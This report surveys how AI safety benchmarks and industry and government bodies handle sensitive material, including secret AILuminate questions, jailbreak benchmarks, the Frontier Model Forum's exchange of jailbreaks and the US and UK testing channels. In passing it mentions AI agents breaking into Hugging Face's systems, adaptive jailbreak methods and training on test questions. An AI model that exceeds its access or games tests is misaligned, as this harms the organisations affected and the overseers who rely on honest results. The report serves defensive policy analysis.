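Each category has 1,000 of the 12,000 official questions, so a chatbot could give 12 violating answers, all about weapons, and still get an overall grade of "Excellent". The separate weapons grade would reveal the weakness, because 12 violations in 1,000 is 1.2 per cent.

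### Who sees the questions

MLCommons lists more than 24,000 prompts per language, half for practice and half for the official test. It has published results in English and French. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes the four versions of the test it offers.

| Version | Prompts | Who can get the prompts | Evaluator | Can results be published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 | Anyone, under a Creative Commons licence | Open source | No |
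| Offline practice | 12,000 | Developers who ask MLCommons, under its own licence | Open source | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | As for offline practice | Private | No |
| Official | 12,000 | Nobody; the prompts are confidential | Private | Yes |

MLCommons often calls the whole practice set public, but people must request access to everything except the demo prompts. *Technical Users* describes the demo as a sample of the official test, while Ghosh and colleagues describe it as a sample of the practice set. The second description is much more plausible, because otherwise a tenth of the official test would be public.

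Some people outside MLCommons have seen official questions, because three suppliers wrote most of the prompts. Their contracts bar them from licensing the same prompts to anyone else. One contractor, Toloka, had six weeks to produce its dataset and sent MLCommons a batch each week for review. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, the suppliers produced more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and MLCommons split them into practice and official sets. A supplier may therefore not know which of its questions are official.

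The biggest risk of a leak comes from running the test. To grade a chatbot, MLCommons has to send it all 12,000 official questions, often on servers controlled by the chatbot's developer. The developer, which has the most to gain from training on the questions, could therefore record them. In *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, MLCommons asks people not to record, share or train on its prompts. Ghosh and colleagues list this risk among the ways the benchmark could fail, and say that a developer who breaks the integrity rules can be permanently banned.

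MLCommons has agreements with AI providers that let it submit thousands of suspicious-looking prompts without triggering their abuse detection. It would make sense for those agreements to also forbid the providers from recording the prompts. After an official test, developers receive only a final grade report, which doesn't list the questions their system failed. MLCommons also keeps the evaluator's training data from everyone, including its own members.

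### Training on the test

Benchmark developers might withhold test questions because a model could learn the answers in training, or because the questions and answers are themselves dangerous. MLCommons gives the first reason. Models are trained on vast collections of text, which can accidentally include a published test. A model may then handle those questions well without becoming much safer in general.

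MLCommons (2026) cites BenchRisk, a framework for judging how benchmarks can fail, which gave 26 AI benchmarks a median score of 5 out of 100 for longevity and gave AILuminate 75. MLCommons calls it independent, but AILuminate's developers had already filled in what appears to be an early version of BenchRisk's questionnaire, so they knew many of the criteria while building the test. The low median is still good evidence that most benchmarks wear out quickly.

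MLCommons's conduct also fits its stated reason. It divided the prompts between the practice and official sets at random, whereas an organisation worried about dangerous questions would have sorted them by danger. MLCommons says the 1,200 demo prompts cover the full range of hazards and recommends them to teachers and policymakers. It also reserves the right to publish every prompt it owns.

Most of the questions probably aren't hazardous in themselves. One example from Ghosh and colleagues, "How do I make a bomb?", contains no information about how to make one. The answers can be much more hazardous. If a chatbot fails 2 per cent of the weapons questions, MLCommons receives 20 violating answers, and some may contain usable instructions. It keeps answers for purposes such as checking the evaluator. These stored answers may need better protection than the questions, although most of MLCommons's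 published secrecy rules concern the questions and the evaluator.

Because the secret is a set of questions, MLCommons can replace it. It holds reserve prompts to rotate into the official test, and compares results on old and new questions to detect leaks. Suppose a chatbot violates the standard on 1 per cent of the old questions. On 1,000 new questions of equal difficulty, it should give about 10 violating answers. If it gives 30, the old questions have probably leaked.

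It is hard to know whether new questions are as difficult as the old ones. MLCommons plans to use item response theory, a statistical method from school and medical examinations that estimates each question's difficulty from how different test-takers answer it. It is building this system during 2026, and will also let volunteers from member organisations and authenticated members of the public write prompts. More authors should produce more varied questions, but more people will then know part of the test. MLCommons could reduce this risk by never telling authors which of their questions it uses.

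### The jailbreak benchmark

The only deceptions in AILuminate's ordinary questions are simple ones, such as a user claiming to be a safety researcher. MLCommons has since added a jailbreak benchmark, and Goel, Parrish and colleagues introduced version 0.5 in *AILuminate Security*. The benchmark applies attack techniques to prompts from the same hazard categories and measures the "resilience gap", the difference between a model's safety under normal conditions and under attack. According to MLCommons, all 39 models tested did worse under attack than in the ordinary safety test.

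Publishing these prompts would be riskier than publishing the ordinary questions. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* gives results without naming the models, so neither attackers looking for the weakest model nor customers trying to avoid it can identify it from the results. MLCommons attributes the anonymity to its policy for unfinished benchmarks, which is to test models with downloadable weights and remove their names, rather than to the danger of helping attackers.

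A fixed list of attacks will also miss a great deal, even if nobody leaks it. In an early study for AILuminate, the company PRISM Eval adjusted its prompts based on the target model's responses. The prompts' success rate rose from 8 to 78 per cent in fewer than five steps, and techniques that worked on one model often did worse on another. These preliminary results suggest that a good grade is weak evidence that a model can withstand a skilled attacker who can keep trying.

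### Can outsiders check a hidden test?

Outsiders have to take a hidden test's results on trust because they can't see whether the official questions are realistic. A company that gets a poor grade also can't find out which answers caused it. MLCommons has a commercial relationship with some of the companies it grades, since it offered to include the systems of the first version's sponsors in the results.

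MLCommons replies that "the methodology should be open even when the prompts themselves must remain private". It plans to record who wrote each prompt, when and why, so that others can audit its choices. Developers can check the benchmark more directly by reading the practice set, whose 12,000 questions closely resemble the hidden ones because both sets were drawn at random from the same pool. They can also compare their practice and official grades, and MLCommons will investigate if the two differ significantly.

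This is a good answer for the questions, but a weaker one for the evaluator. Ghosh and colleagues found that the evaluator's mistakes were the largest source of error they observed. They designed it to miss as few dangerous answers as possible, so it also flags many acceptable ones. The same bias affects the reference system's results, which reduces the effect on grades. But outsiders can't inspect the evaluator, because a developer with a copy could filter its chatbot's answers and get a perfect score without making the chatbot perfectly safe.

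MLCommons also makes criticism harder than it needs to be. Its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit anyone from publishing unofficial results, even from the demo prompts, although the demo's licence lets anyone reuse those prompts. A researcher who found that a highly graded chatbot failed many of them would break the guidelines by reporting it. MLCommons has good reason to stop companies from advertising practice grades as official ones, but it could still allow independent researchers to publish clearly labelled results. It could also let an outside auditor examine the evaluator and a sample of the official questions in confidence.

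### A secret test is easier to keep than a dangerous finding

AILuminate shows that an open consortium can keep material secret indefinitely if its rules allow it. Volunteers design the test in an open working group, while MLCommons owns the questions and runs the official tests. CoSAI could not copy this under OASIS's current rules, because the official questions would be project documents, which must be kept on a public tool.

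But keeping test questions secret is much easier than handling a dangerous finding. If someone leaks the questions, MLCommons can retire them and test the chatbots again. The leak would make some grades unreliable and cost money, but it probably wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. Nobody can retire a leaked method for getting weapons instructions out of a model in the same way. Also, very few people need to see the questions, whereas developers whose models share a weakness need to exchange its details to fix it.

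AILuminate's grades also reveal little about a leading model's capabilities. A chatbot may be able to explain how to make a weapon even if it refuses every question about weapons, and a response can violate the standard by giving useless instructions or merely expressing approval. Peter Mattson, the president of MLCommons, told AIwire (*Shining a Light on AI Risks*, 2024) that the benchmark is aimed at "AI product safety", meaning near-term, practical hazards to users or from them.

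Withheld questions can also be used to measure capabilities. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions with both useful and harmful applications, which the company Scale AI developed with a US government centre. Scale tested roughly 30 leading models, which were generally about 50 per cent accurate, though the best reached about 67 per cent. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. Scale's Max Fenkell said the questions were withheld so that they would be new to the models, the same reason MLCommons gives.

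### The AI Alliance

The AI Alliance, which is separate from NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance, also works on public benchmarks and AI safety. IBM and Meta launched it in December 2023 with more than 50 other organisations, according to Fortune's *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance* (2023). The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2023) noted that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were absent.

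Its founders argued that openness would make AI safer as well as more widely available. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that "it's better when AI is developed openly" because more people can benefit from it and build on it (24/7 Wall St., *IBM (IBM), Meta Platforms (META) Are AI’s Good Guys*, 2023). The Alliance promised to pool its members' knowledge to address safety concerns. IBM argued in its launch statement that sharing knowledge would help developers identify and reduce risks before releasing a product (covered in Lucariello, *IBM and Meta Launch Global AI Alliance with Dozens of Partners*, 2023).

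That argument is convincing for many ordinary faults, since more testers will find more of them. It is harder to apply to a dangerous weakness in a downloadable model, because the developer has to fix it before release and the testers need somewhere private to discuss it until then. So even strong supporters of open models have a reason to want some confidential testing.

In June 2025, when it had more than 180 members, the AI Alliance (2025) announced that it had incorporated as two non-profits. It describes one as a research and education organisation, whose work includes open-source evaluation and safety research, and the other as an industry association that builds open-source AI and promotes it to industry and government. The Alliance governs its core projects itself and keeps them in its own GitHub organisation. It also supports projects that remain under a member's control.

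It is unclear whether any of the Alliance's safety projects handles non-public material. A member could run a benchmark with secret questions as a supported project, keeping the questions on its own servers and publishing everything else. The Alliance could also run one as a core project without asking an outside host to change its rules, since GitHub offers private repositories. But it would need staff to guard the questions and run the tests, and agreements with the companies whose models it wanted to grade.

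## The Frontier Model Forum: confidential exchange among leading developers

MLCommons tries to keep AI developers from seeing its secret questions. The Frontier Model Forum has a harder task, because it exists partly so that rival developers can share dangerous material with each other in confidence. Under an agreement from March 2025, its members can exchange jailbreaks, intelligence on attackers, and findings about "capabilities of concern" (the Forum's term for AI capabilities that could cause large-scale harm to society). If a member finds a jailbreak that affects its own model and those of four other members, it could send them the full prompt through the Forum.

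### Who belongs

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, listed the same six members for a US House subcommittee on 4 June 2026 (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*), and there is no sign of a change since. All six have also sponsored CoSAI at some point, which gave them an open venue as well.

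The Forum is a non-profit in the US tax category for trade associations, and its policy forbids lobbying. Its members fund it through fees and have representatives on its operating board, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives operating revenue of $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025, which is very little for companies of this size. At least four of the six board members work in policy or public affairs. Their technical colleagues presumably exchange the jailbreaks, since the Forum says the agreement brings together the teams that build defences.

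To join, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year, so a company can qualify while trailing the leaders by several months. The other conditions in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* are harder for a small company to meet: it must publish guidelines for assessing and reducing risks, conduct safety reviews that can delay or stop a release, support outside research, and make financial contributions for at least three years.

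### What the agreement covers

Before the agreement existed, the Forum arranged briefings for researchers at other member companies about jailbreaks Anthropic was publishing and OpenAI's reports on people who misuse its models. Members' experts and lawyers then spent about a year deciding what else the companies could share, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. They settled on three categories, and the examples below are the Forum's own.

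| Category | Examples | What another developer could do with the information |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, other inputs designed to defeat a model, data poisoning | Test its own models for the same weakness and repair them |
| Threats | Possible attackers, their methods, technical traces of an attack | Search its own systems for the same attacker |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, to cyberattacks, or to acting without human direction | Check whether its own model has the ability, and add safeguards before release |

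The agreement is voluntary, so a member that finds a serious jailbreak may still keep it to itself. Members may use the information they receive only for the nine purposes listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), which include detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards and doing safety research. Several entries repeat that the use must be for safety and security only.

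A company that received the five-vendor jailbreak could add it to its own tests, or generate similar prompts and train its model to refuse them, but it could not quote the result in a sales pitch to a rival's customers. The Linux and OASIS procedures mostly control who may read a report. The Forum also limits what readers may do with it, which makes sense for six companies that compete for the same customers.

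The Forum does not appear to have published the agreement itself, so outsiders can't tell how many people in each company may read a report, how long the duty of confidentiality lasts or what happens to a member that breaks it. They also can't tell whether the Forum's own staff see the reports, or whether a member must warn an affected developer outside the group. The Linux distributions' list publishes its rules on most of these points, and attackers have gained nothing useful from reading them. The Forum could probably publish its rules too.

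### What the lawyers will allow

The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law. It gives few details, but public guidance gives a rough idea of what a cautious lawyer would allow.

In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a statement on sharing cybersecurity information. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement treated properly designed exchanges of technical threat data as unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Information about prices, output, costs, customers or strategic plans is much more sensitive. The statement doesn't necessarily settle whether competitors may coordinate on the pace of AI development, the capabilities of their models or the timing of releases.

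This distinction matters for the Forum's three categories. A prompt that defeats a filter is technical data much like the data the agencies had in mind, and it reveals very little about the developer's plans. A test result showing that an unreleased model can carry out a difficult cyberattack also reveals how good the model is. If the developer adds that it will hold the model back for two months, its competitors learn when to expect a new product. A lawyer might allow the prompt, remove the model's name and exact score from the test result, and forbid any mention of the delay.

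In 2023 the two agencies withdrew other guidance, which had recognised a "safety zone" for information exchanges between competitors. *Eerie Exchanges?* (Eichlin, Tween and Latham, 2024) describes the zone. An independent third party had to run the exchange, the data had to be at least three months old, and at least five companies had to contribute, with none supplying more than a quarter of any combined statistic. The agencies designed the zone for healthcare, but other industries relied on it too. It would have suited the Forum poorly anyway, because a three-month-old jailbreak is often useless to defenders.

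The agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They sought public comment on a replacement in early 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. The Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance by the autumn, and companies can already ask it to review a planned collaboration.

Officials have been fairly relaxed about narrow safety work. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, has offered a meeting to AI developers with concerns. Jonathan Kanter, one of his predecessors, argued that genuine collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. The argument in Washington is mainly about a much bigger request. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported on 7 October that AI companies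 had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so they could slow development together.

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a joint slowdown can look like an agreement to restrict output or innovation, which is a standard antitrust offence. Sharing a jailbreak doesn't require anyone to slow down, so Forum members should still be able to warn each other about flaws if Congress refuses the antitrust exemption, though their lawyers may become more nervous about any discussion of capabilities.

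### Evidence of use

The Frontier Model Forum published its main account of the exchange, the *Progress Update*, in February 2026, eleven months after announcing the agreement. The update says that members had successfully shared information under the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols. In May the Forum added that the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

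A repository suggests that members share collections of jailbreaks as well as individual ones. A collection is especially useful for testing because a developer can run the whole set against each new model to see whether an old weakness has returned. A leaked collection is also more dangerous than a single leaked prompt. The Forum doesn't say how many jailbreaks the repositories contain, how many companies contributed, or how quickly anyone fixed a model as a result.

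The evidence about dangerous capabilities is much weaker. The progress update lists capabilities of concern among the subjects the Forum has procedures for, and then says that members shared "the covered information above". That phrase, read literally, covers all three categories. But none of the specific examples is a capability finding, such as a report that a model can now help with a particular step in making a pathogen. Meserole told Congress that the private channel is for information about capabilities as well as vulnerabilities and threats, but he gave no example of a capability finding that anyone had shared.

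The closest thing to an example concerns dual-use prompts, questions that a scientist or security engineer might ask for good reasons and an attacker for bad ones. The Forum says it used the agreement to develop guidance on how models should answer such questions about biology and cybersecurity, and datasets for testing the models. Members probably had to discuss which answers would help an attacker, but they could do so without revealing what any company's unreleased model could do.

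Members may also have exchanged capability findings and decided that even a general description was too sensitive to publish. The Forum's reporting tiers for biological tests would keep many such details private. But members also have ordinary reasons to share less in this category. A company that receives a jailbreak can start work on a fix the same day, but one that learns a competitor's model has become better at cyberattacks can mostly just run more tests. Capability findings are also closer to trade secrets, and the antitrust guidance is least clear about them.

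Members therefore probably share information about vulnerabilities, though the Forum is the only source for most of the details. It isn't yet clear whether they share significant findings about dangerous capabilities.

### Copying models

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) is the best independent report of the exchange. It reported on 6 April that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", a subject with obvious commercial value. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The Forum calls distillation adversarial when someone copies another company's model without permission, often in breach of that company's terms of service.

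Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, but OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, according to the full Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The companies wanted to detect copying more reliably, identify those responsible and stop them.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) argues that a copied model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole added that if the copier then lets anyone download the model, attackers of all kinds can use it without worrying about safeguards.

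But the companies have a strong financial interest too. Cheap imitations could take their customers, and one of Bloomberg's sources said US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. Senior US officials have described it as theft. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* criticises this focus on unfair competition and argues that national security is the real reason to act. It also notes that nobody knows how much of the Chinese model Kimi's ability comes from distillation rather than its developers' own work. When Bloomberg reported on the exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not provided evidence of how much Chinese models in general depend on distillation.

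If a company copied a developer's model and added excellent safeguards, the safety argument for stopping it would be much weaker, but the developer would lose just as many customers. The Forum's limits on use don't separate the safety motive from the commercial one. A member may use shared information to improve threat detection "solely for safety and security purposes", but the same detection system also protects its revenue.

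The exchange could also cause antitrust problems that sharing a jailbreak would not. To identify a copier, a company may need to describe the behaviour of a customer's account. If three competitors then agreed to refuse service to that customer, regulators might regard it as a boycott. It would be safer for the companies to share the technical signs of copying and each decide independently whom to block. Bloomberg's sources said that uncertainty about antitrust law was already limiting the exchange, and Meserole told Congress that guidance on this would be especially valuable.

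The Forum's critics have good reason to see a commercial motive here, but the danger could still be real. Because of that motive, outsiders should want stronger evidence for claims about copying than for a jailbreak warning, which puts the sender at some disadvantage and helps its rivals.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Forum's issue brief of May 2026 tries to separate three activities that people often confuse. The table condenses its comparison.

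| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After an incident, by a deadline | While the incident is happening |
| Who communicates | Developers, researchers and governments, in all directions | Usually a company to a public authority | The company's own teams, with outside help if needed |
| Purpose | To learn and prevent harm | To let authorities oversee the industry | To contain the damage and recover |
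| Usually compulsory? | No | Yes | Depends on the incident |

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July illustrates the difference. Stopping the agents and securing their test environment was incident response. Formally notifying a government authority would have been incident reporting. Telling Anthropic and Google which control had failed, so they could check their own, would have been information sharing.

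The Forum does the last of these and says in its slides for a US government workshop that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. SAFE, the Linux Foundation's proposed exchange, would combine elements the Forum wants to keep separate. Its members would have to file confidential reports by a deadline, but an industry body would receive and analyse the reports for everyone's benefit.

The Forum argues that companies would tell their competitors less about weaknesses if doing so automatically created a duty to tell a regulator. It therefore wants lawmakers to design reporting rules so that taking part in an exchange does not trigger a report. It also wants clearer legal protections, because members will hold back if they fear penalties, lawsuits or the loss of a competitive advantage.

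This is sensible as long as telling the Forum about an event doesn't also excuse a company from reporting it. Lawmakers could make the duty to report depend on the event itself, so that telling the Forum would neither create the duty nor remove it. A company whose agent broke into a hospital's network would then have to report the break-in whether or not it had told its competitors.

The brief doesn't specify the desired protections, but Meserole's testimony gives more detail. He asked for guidance on what companies may share with each other under antitrust and export control law. Export control law is a bigger problem for a closed forum than for an open project, which can usually rely on the exemption for published information. He also wanted agencies to explain when they might have to make public the sensitive information that companies give them voluntarily. He did not ask for immunity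 from lawsuits, which critics of SAFE consider the most important protection. Meserole said he was avoiding advocating particular policies, so his list may not include everything the members want.

### Who checks the members?

When the Forum was founded, Fortune (2023) discussed the risk that companies would use it to influence the rules that bind them. One interviewee, Fagan, thought policymakers, not the companies, were responsible for preventing undue influence. The Forum's launch post, *Our purpose*, promised an advisory board with a diversity of backgrounds. A 2024 version of the Forum's governance page still said that a global advisory board would inform its work, but by September 2026 the page no longer mentioned one. Members' representatives oversee the Forum, and there is no public sign of an outside body that checks whether members share their findings or follow the limits on how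 those findings may be used.

An outside test published in July 2026 suggests that exchange alone hasn't brought members' safeguards to the same level. FAR.AI, an AI security non-profit, ran the same set of attacks on four leading models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports 249 "universal" jailbreaks for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, each of which worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a risk area. It reports none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. All three developers had belonged to the sharing agreement for 16 months.

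Gemini 3.1 dates from the start of 2026, so a newer Google model might do better. FAR.AI built its attacks from techniques that were already public, so Google didn't need the Forum to learn about them. The gap is therefore better evidence about how much each company invested in defence than about what members told each other. But it shows why outsiders can't treat membership as proof of strong safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that before the leaderboard, developers described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with an earlier version.

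The Forum could answer much of this criticism by publishing a few statistics. Openwall reports how many flaws its private Linux lists receive and how long each embargo lasts. The Forum could likewise publish the number of reports in each category, the share that led a recipient to change a model, and the typical time to a fix. With only six members, it would have to avoid figures that identify one company, but yearly totals would reveal nothing an attacker could use. An independent auditor could also check how recipients responded to a sample of reports.

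Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a safety standards body that would be more ambitious than the Forum. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they are modelling it on FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine its members, and it answers to a federal regulator. If the new body had similar powers but no regulator above it, the companies would still be judging themselves, though perhaps by stricter rules. The plan also suggests that half of the Forum's members want standards that the Forum doesn't enforce under its voluntary agreement.

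### Developers outside the group

The Forum's small membership limits the reach of its warnings. The jailbreaks that the CERT Coordination Center handled in 2025 affected products from eight companies, only five of which belong to the Forum. A warning sent through the Forum alone would not have reached the other three, DeepSeek, Mistral and X.

Small companies that adapt someone else's downloadable model have even less access to the exchange, because they can't meet the Forum's conditions. If members quietly fix their own hosted models, a small company may keep running a vulnerable model without knowing it.

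Developers of open models have another complaint. In July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies were warning policymakers about powerful models with downloadable weights, and that developers of closed models stand to benefit if officials scrutinise open ones more closely. But the Forum's conditions don't exclude open models, and Meta, which helped launch the AI Alliance to promote open AI, has been a member since 2024. Developers are excluded mostly because of size, money and the required safety procedures.

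AI Central, a newsletter critical of these arrangements, argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model can pass it. The newsletter is discussing joint testing and standards, which give companies more power over each other than exchanging jailbreaks does. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, some lawmakers and smaller technology companies similarly fear that an antitrust waiver for safety work would strengthen the largest developers.

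The Forum argues that its narrow membership makes the exchange useful. It says these six companies are the most directly engaged in building defences against the most serious risks, and that a broad exchange would overwhelm them with reports of little value. A small group is also less likely to leak. These are good reasons to limit who receives a working jailbreak, but they don't justify withholding a warning from a developer outside the group whose own product is affected.

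In February 2026 the Forum said it would try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and in May it was still working on this. It also plans to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. These tools might be more useful to small developers than membership.

### What the Forum publishes

Only part of the Forum's work is confidential. By September 2026 the Forum's *Publications* listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, along with its comments to government agencies. They cover subjects such as security practices for AI agents, outside assessments of developers, and thresholds for biological risk. Most are general guidance of the kind that CoSAI could publish under OASIS's rules. They help outsiders understand how members think about risk, but don't show whether members follow their own advice.

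The Forum also supports outside researchers through the AI Safety Fund. One grant paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use the test. Another grant paid for about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. The Forum's annual report said the dataset and related research papers were awaiting a review of information hazards.

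The Forum's newest product may do more to connect private findings with public discussion. In autumn 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presented a method for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anthropic had published an early draft of its own severity scale in July, after working on it with its partners in Project Glasswing. The Forum's version gives a jailbreak a score from zero to three on each of four questions:

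- How much does it add to what an attacker could already do?
- How many kinds of attack does it unlock?
- How easily can someone use it?
- How easily can someone find it?

The answers combine into an overall rating from low to critical. Added capability matters most, and it limits how far the other scores can change the rating. For example, a jailbreak might get a model to help flood a website with traffic, a service criminals already sell. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, such a jailbreak could score zero for added capability even if it was easy to use. One that gave an attacker nearly everything the model could do without safeguards would score three.

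A member could tell the public that it had found and fixed a jailbreak rated critical, but give the prompt only to developers who needed to test for it. Outsiders could then compare how often different companies found critical jailbreaks and how quickly they fixed them. But they would have to trust each company's scoring, and the Forum is still testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings. It has invited comments from anyone until 21 December 2026.

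## Government channels for AI threats and dangerous-capability tests

The Frontier Model Forum can keep information confidential among six companies, but it can't protect them from lawsuits or tell them whether a model's instructions for a nuclear weapon are correct. They need a government for those things. The United States and the United Kingdom have channels for this kind of help, all of which are voluntary so far.

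### What only a state can offer

Suppose a model gives a detailed answer to a question about nuclear weapon design. The developer's staff can't tell whether it is right, because the people who could check it work in government laboratories and most of what they know is classified. Those experts can't write back that a particular step is correct, because that would confirm a secret. They need to talk in a secure facility with someone at the company who has a security clearance (official permission to see classified information, granted after a background check). Neither an open-source foundation nor an industry forum can issue clearances or decide what is classified.

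The US centre that tests AI models, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), can call on such experts. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre develops and runs evaluations with the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and the Department of Energy, whose laboratories design the country's nuclear weapons.

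Governments can also change the law. Only a legislature can protect companies from lawsuits by customers over information the companies share, or exempt an exchange of information from competition law. SAFE has no such protection, and the Forum has asked the US government for clearer rules.

Classification makes it harder to act on a finding. A small developer with no cleared staff can't receive a classified warning. A large one may have two cleared employees who aren't allowed to tell the engineers what to fix.

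### Four channels

| Channel | Members | Legal basis | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's AI playbook | US agencies, companies and foreign partners | Voluntary guidance, which relies on a 2015 law to protect those who share | Attacks on AI systems and flaws in them | Published in January 2025, with no sign of a newer edition |
| AI information-sharing centre | Undecided, but meant to serve critical infrastructure | A White House plan | Threats to AI security | No sign that it has opened |
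| US testing agreements | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI | Voluntary agreements with a NIST centre | Dangerous capabilities and model security | Agreements in place, but the centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government researchers, and developers that give them access | Voluntary agreements | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Running, with about eight times the US centre's budget |

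**The playbook** comes from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency that helps companies and public bodies defend their networks. After two exercises in 2024 that simulated attacks on AI systems, CISA wrote it with members of its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in which agencies and companies plan together for cyberattacks. The playbook lists what a company should put in a report, such as which system is affected, how the company noticed the problem and what help it needs. The company adds a Traffic Light Protocol label to the report, and CISA can compare the report with others and warn people who may be at risk.

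One of the five vendors whose models share a jailbreak could therefore send the prompt to CISA under an AMBER label and ask it to warn the other four. Each vendor would still decide whether to fix its own model. The playbook mainly covers the security of AI systems, so CISA is a less obvious place to report that a model has become good at biology.

**The information-sharing centre** is still mostly a plan. The US has many information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), membership bodies that pass warnings among companies in one sector, such as banking or health. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one devoted to AI and assigned the job to the Department of Homeland Security, NIST's testing centre and the White House's cyber office, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described the centre's progress as an "ongoing policy dialogue"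 and didn't know when it would be finished, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

IT-ISAC, the technology sector's own centre, proposed a simpler approach in its response, *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. The approach has considerable advantages. A hospital that uses an AI assistant already gets its security warnings from the health centre, whose staff know which machines a hospital can't switch off. But a jailbreak affects model developers first, and they don't fit neatly into a system organised around the industries that use their models.

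Since July, the Treasury's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, has also done part of this work. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) quotes trade associations that describe it as a way for industry, infrastructure operators and agencies to find and patch vulnerabilities quickly. Gold Eagle covers software flaws, but the government still has no dedicated exchange for attacks on the models themselves.

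**The US testing agreements** began in August 2024 with Anthropic and OpenAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 5 May 2026, and that the centre had by then renegotiated the first two agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities. The centre became CAISSI this autumn, when President Trump told the executive branch to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

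The agreements let the government test a model before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing agreements* (2026) notes that developers may hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these versions is much more informative than testing the public one, whose refusals can hide what the model knows. It also gives the government access to something more dangerous than any product on the market.

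CAISSI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. Work that depends on classified knowledge presumably goes to the defence, energy or intelligence agencies it works with.

**The UK AI Security Institute** does similar work within the British government's technology department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its current name in February 2025, when ministers put more weight on crime and national security. It has no legal power to demand access to models, so developers provide it by agreement. Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story, puts CAISSI's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's. That implies roughly $80 million for the UK institute, although the UK has far fewer leading developers to test.

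### The 2015 act and AI

Companies that warn each other about cyberattacks in the United States rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Lawyers call it CISA 2015, which invites confusion with the agency. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) and Brown (2026), in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, list its main protections:

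- Companies that share cybersecurity information with each other don't break antitrust law by doing so.
- They are protected from liability for monitoring their own systems for security purposes and for sharing what they find.
- Members of the public can't obtain the information through freedom-of-information requests.
- Companies don't lose trade-secret protection or legal privilege by sharing.
- The act limits what federal agencies may do with the information, and it overrides conflicting state laws.

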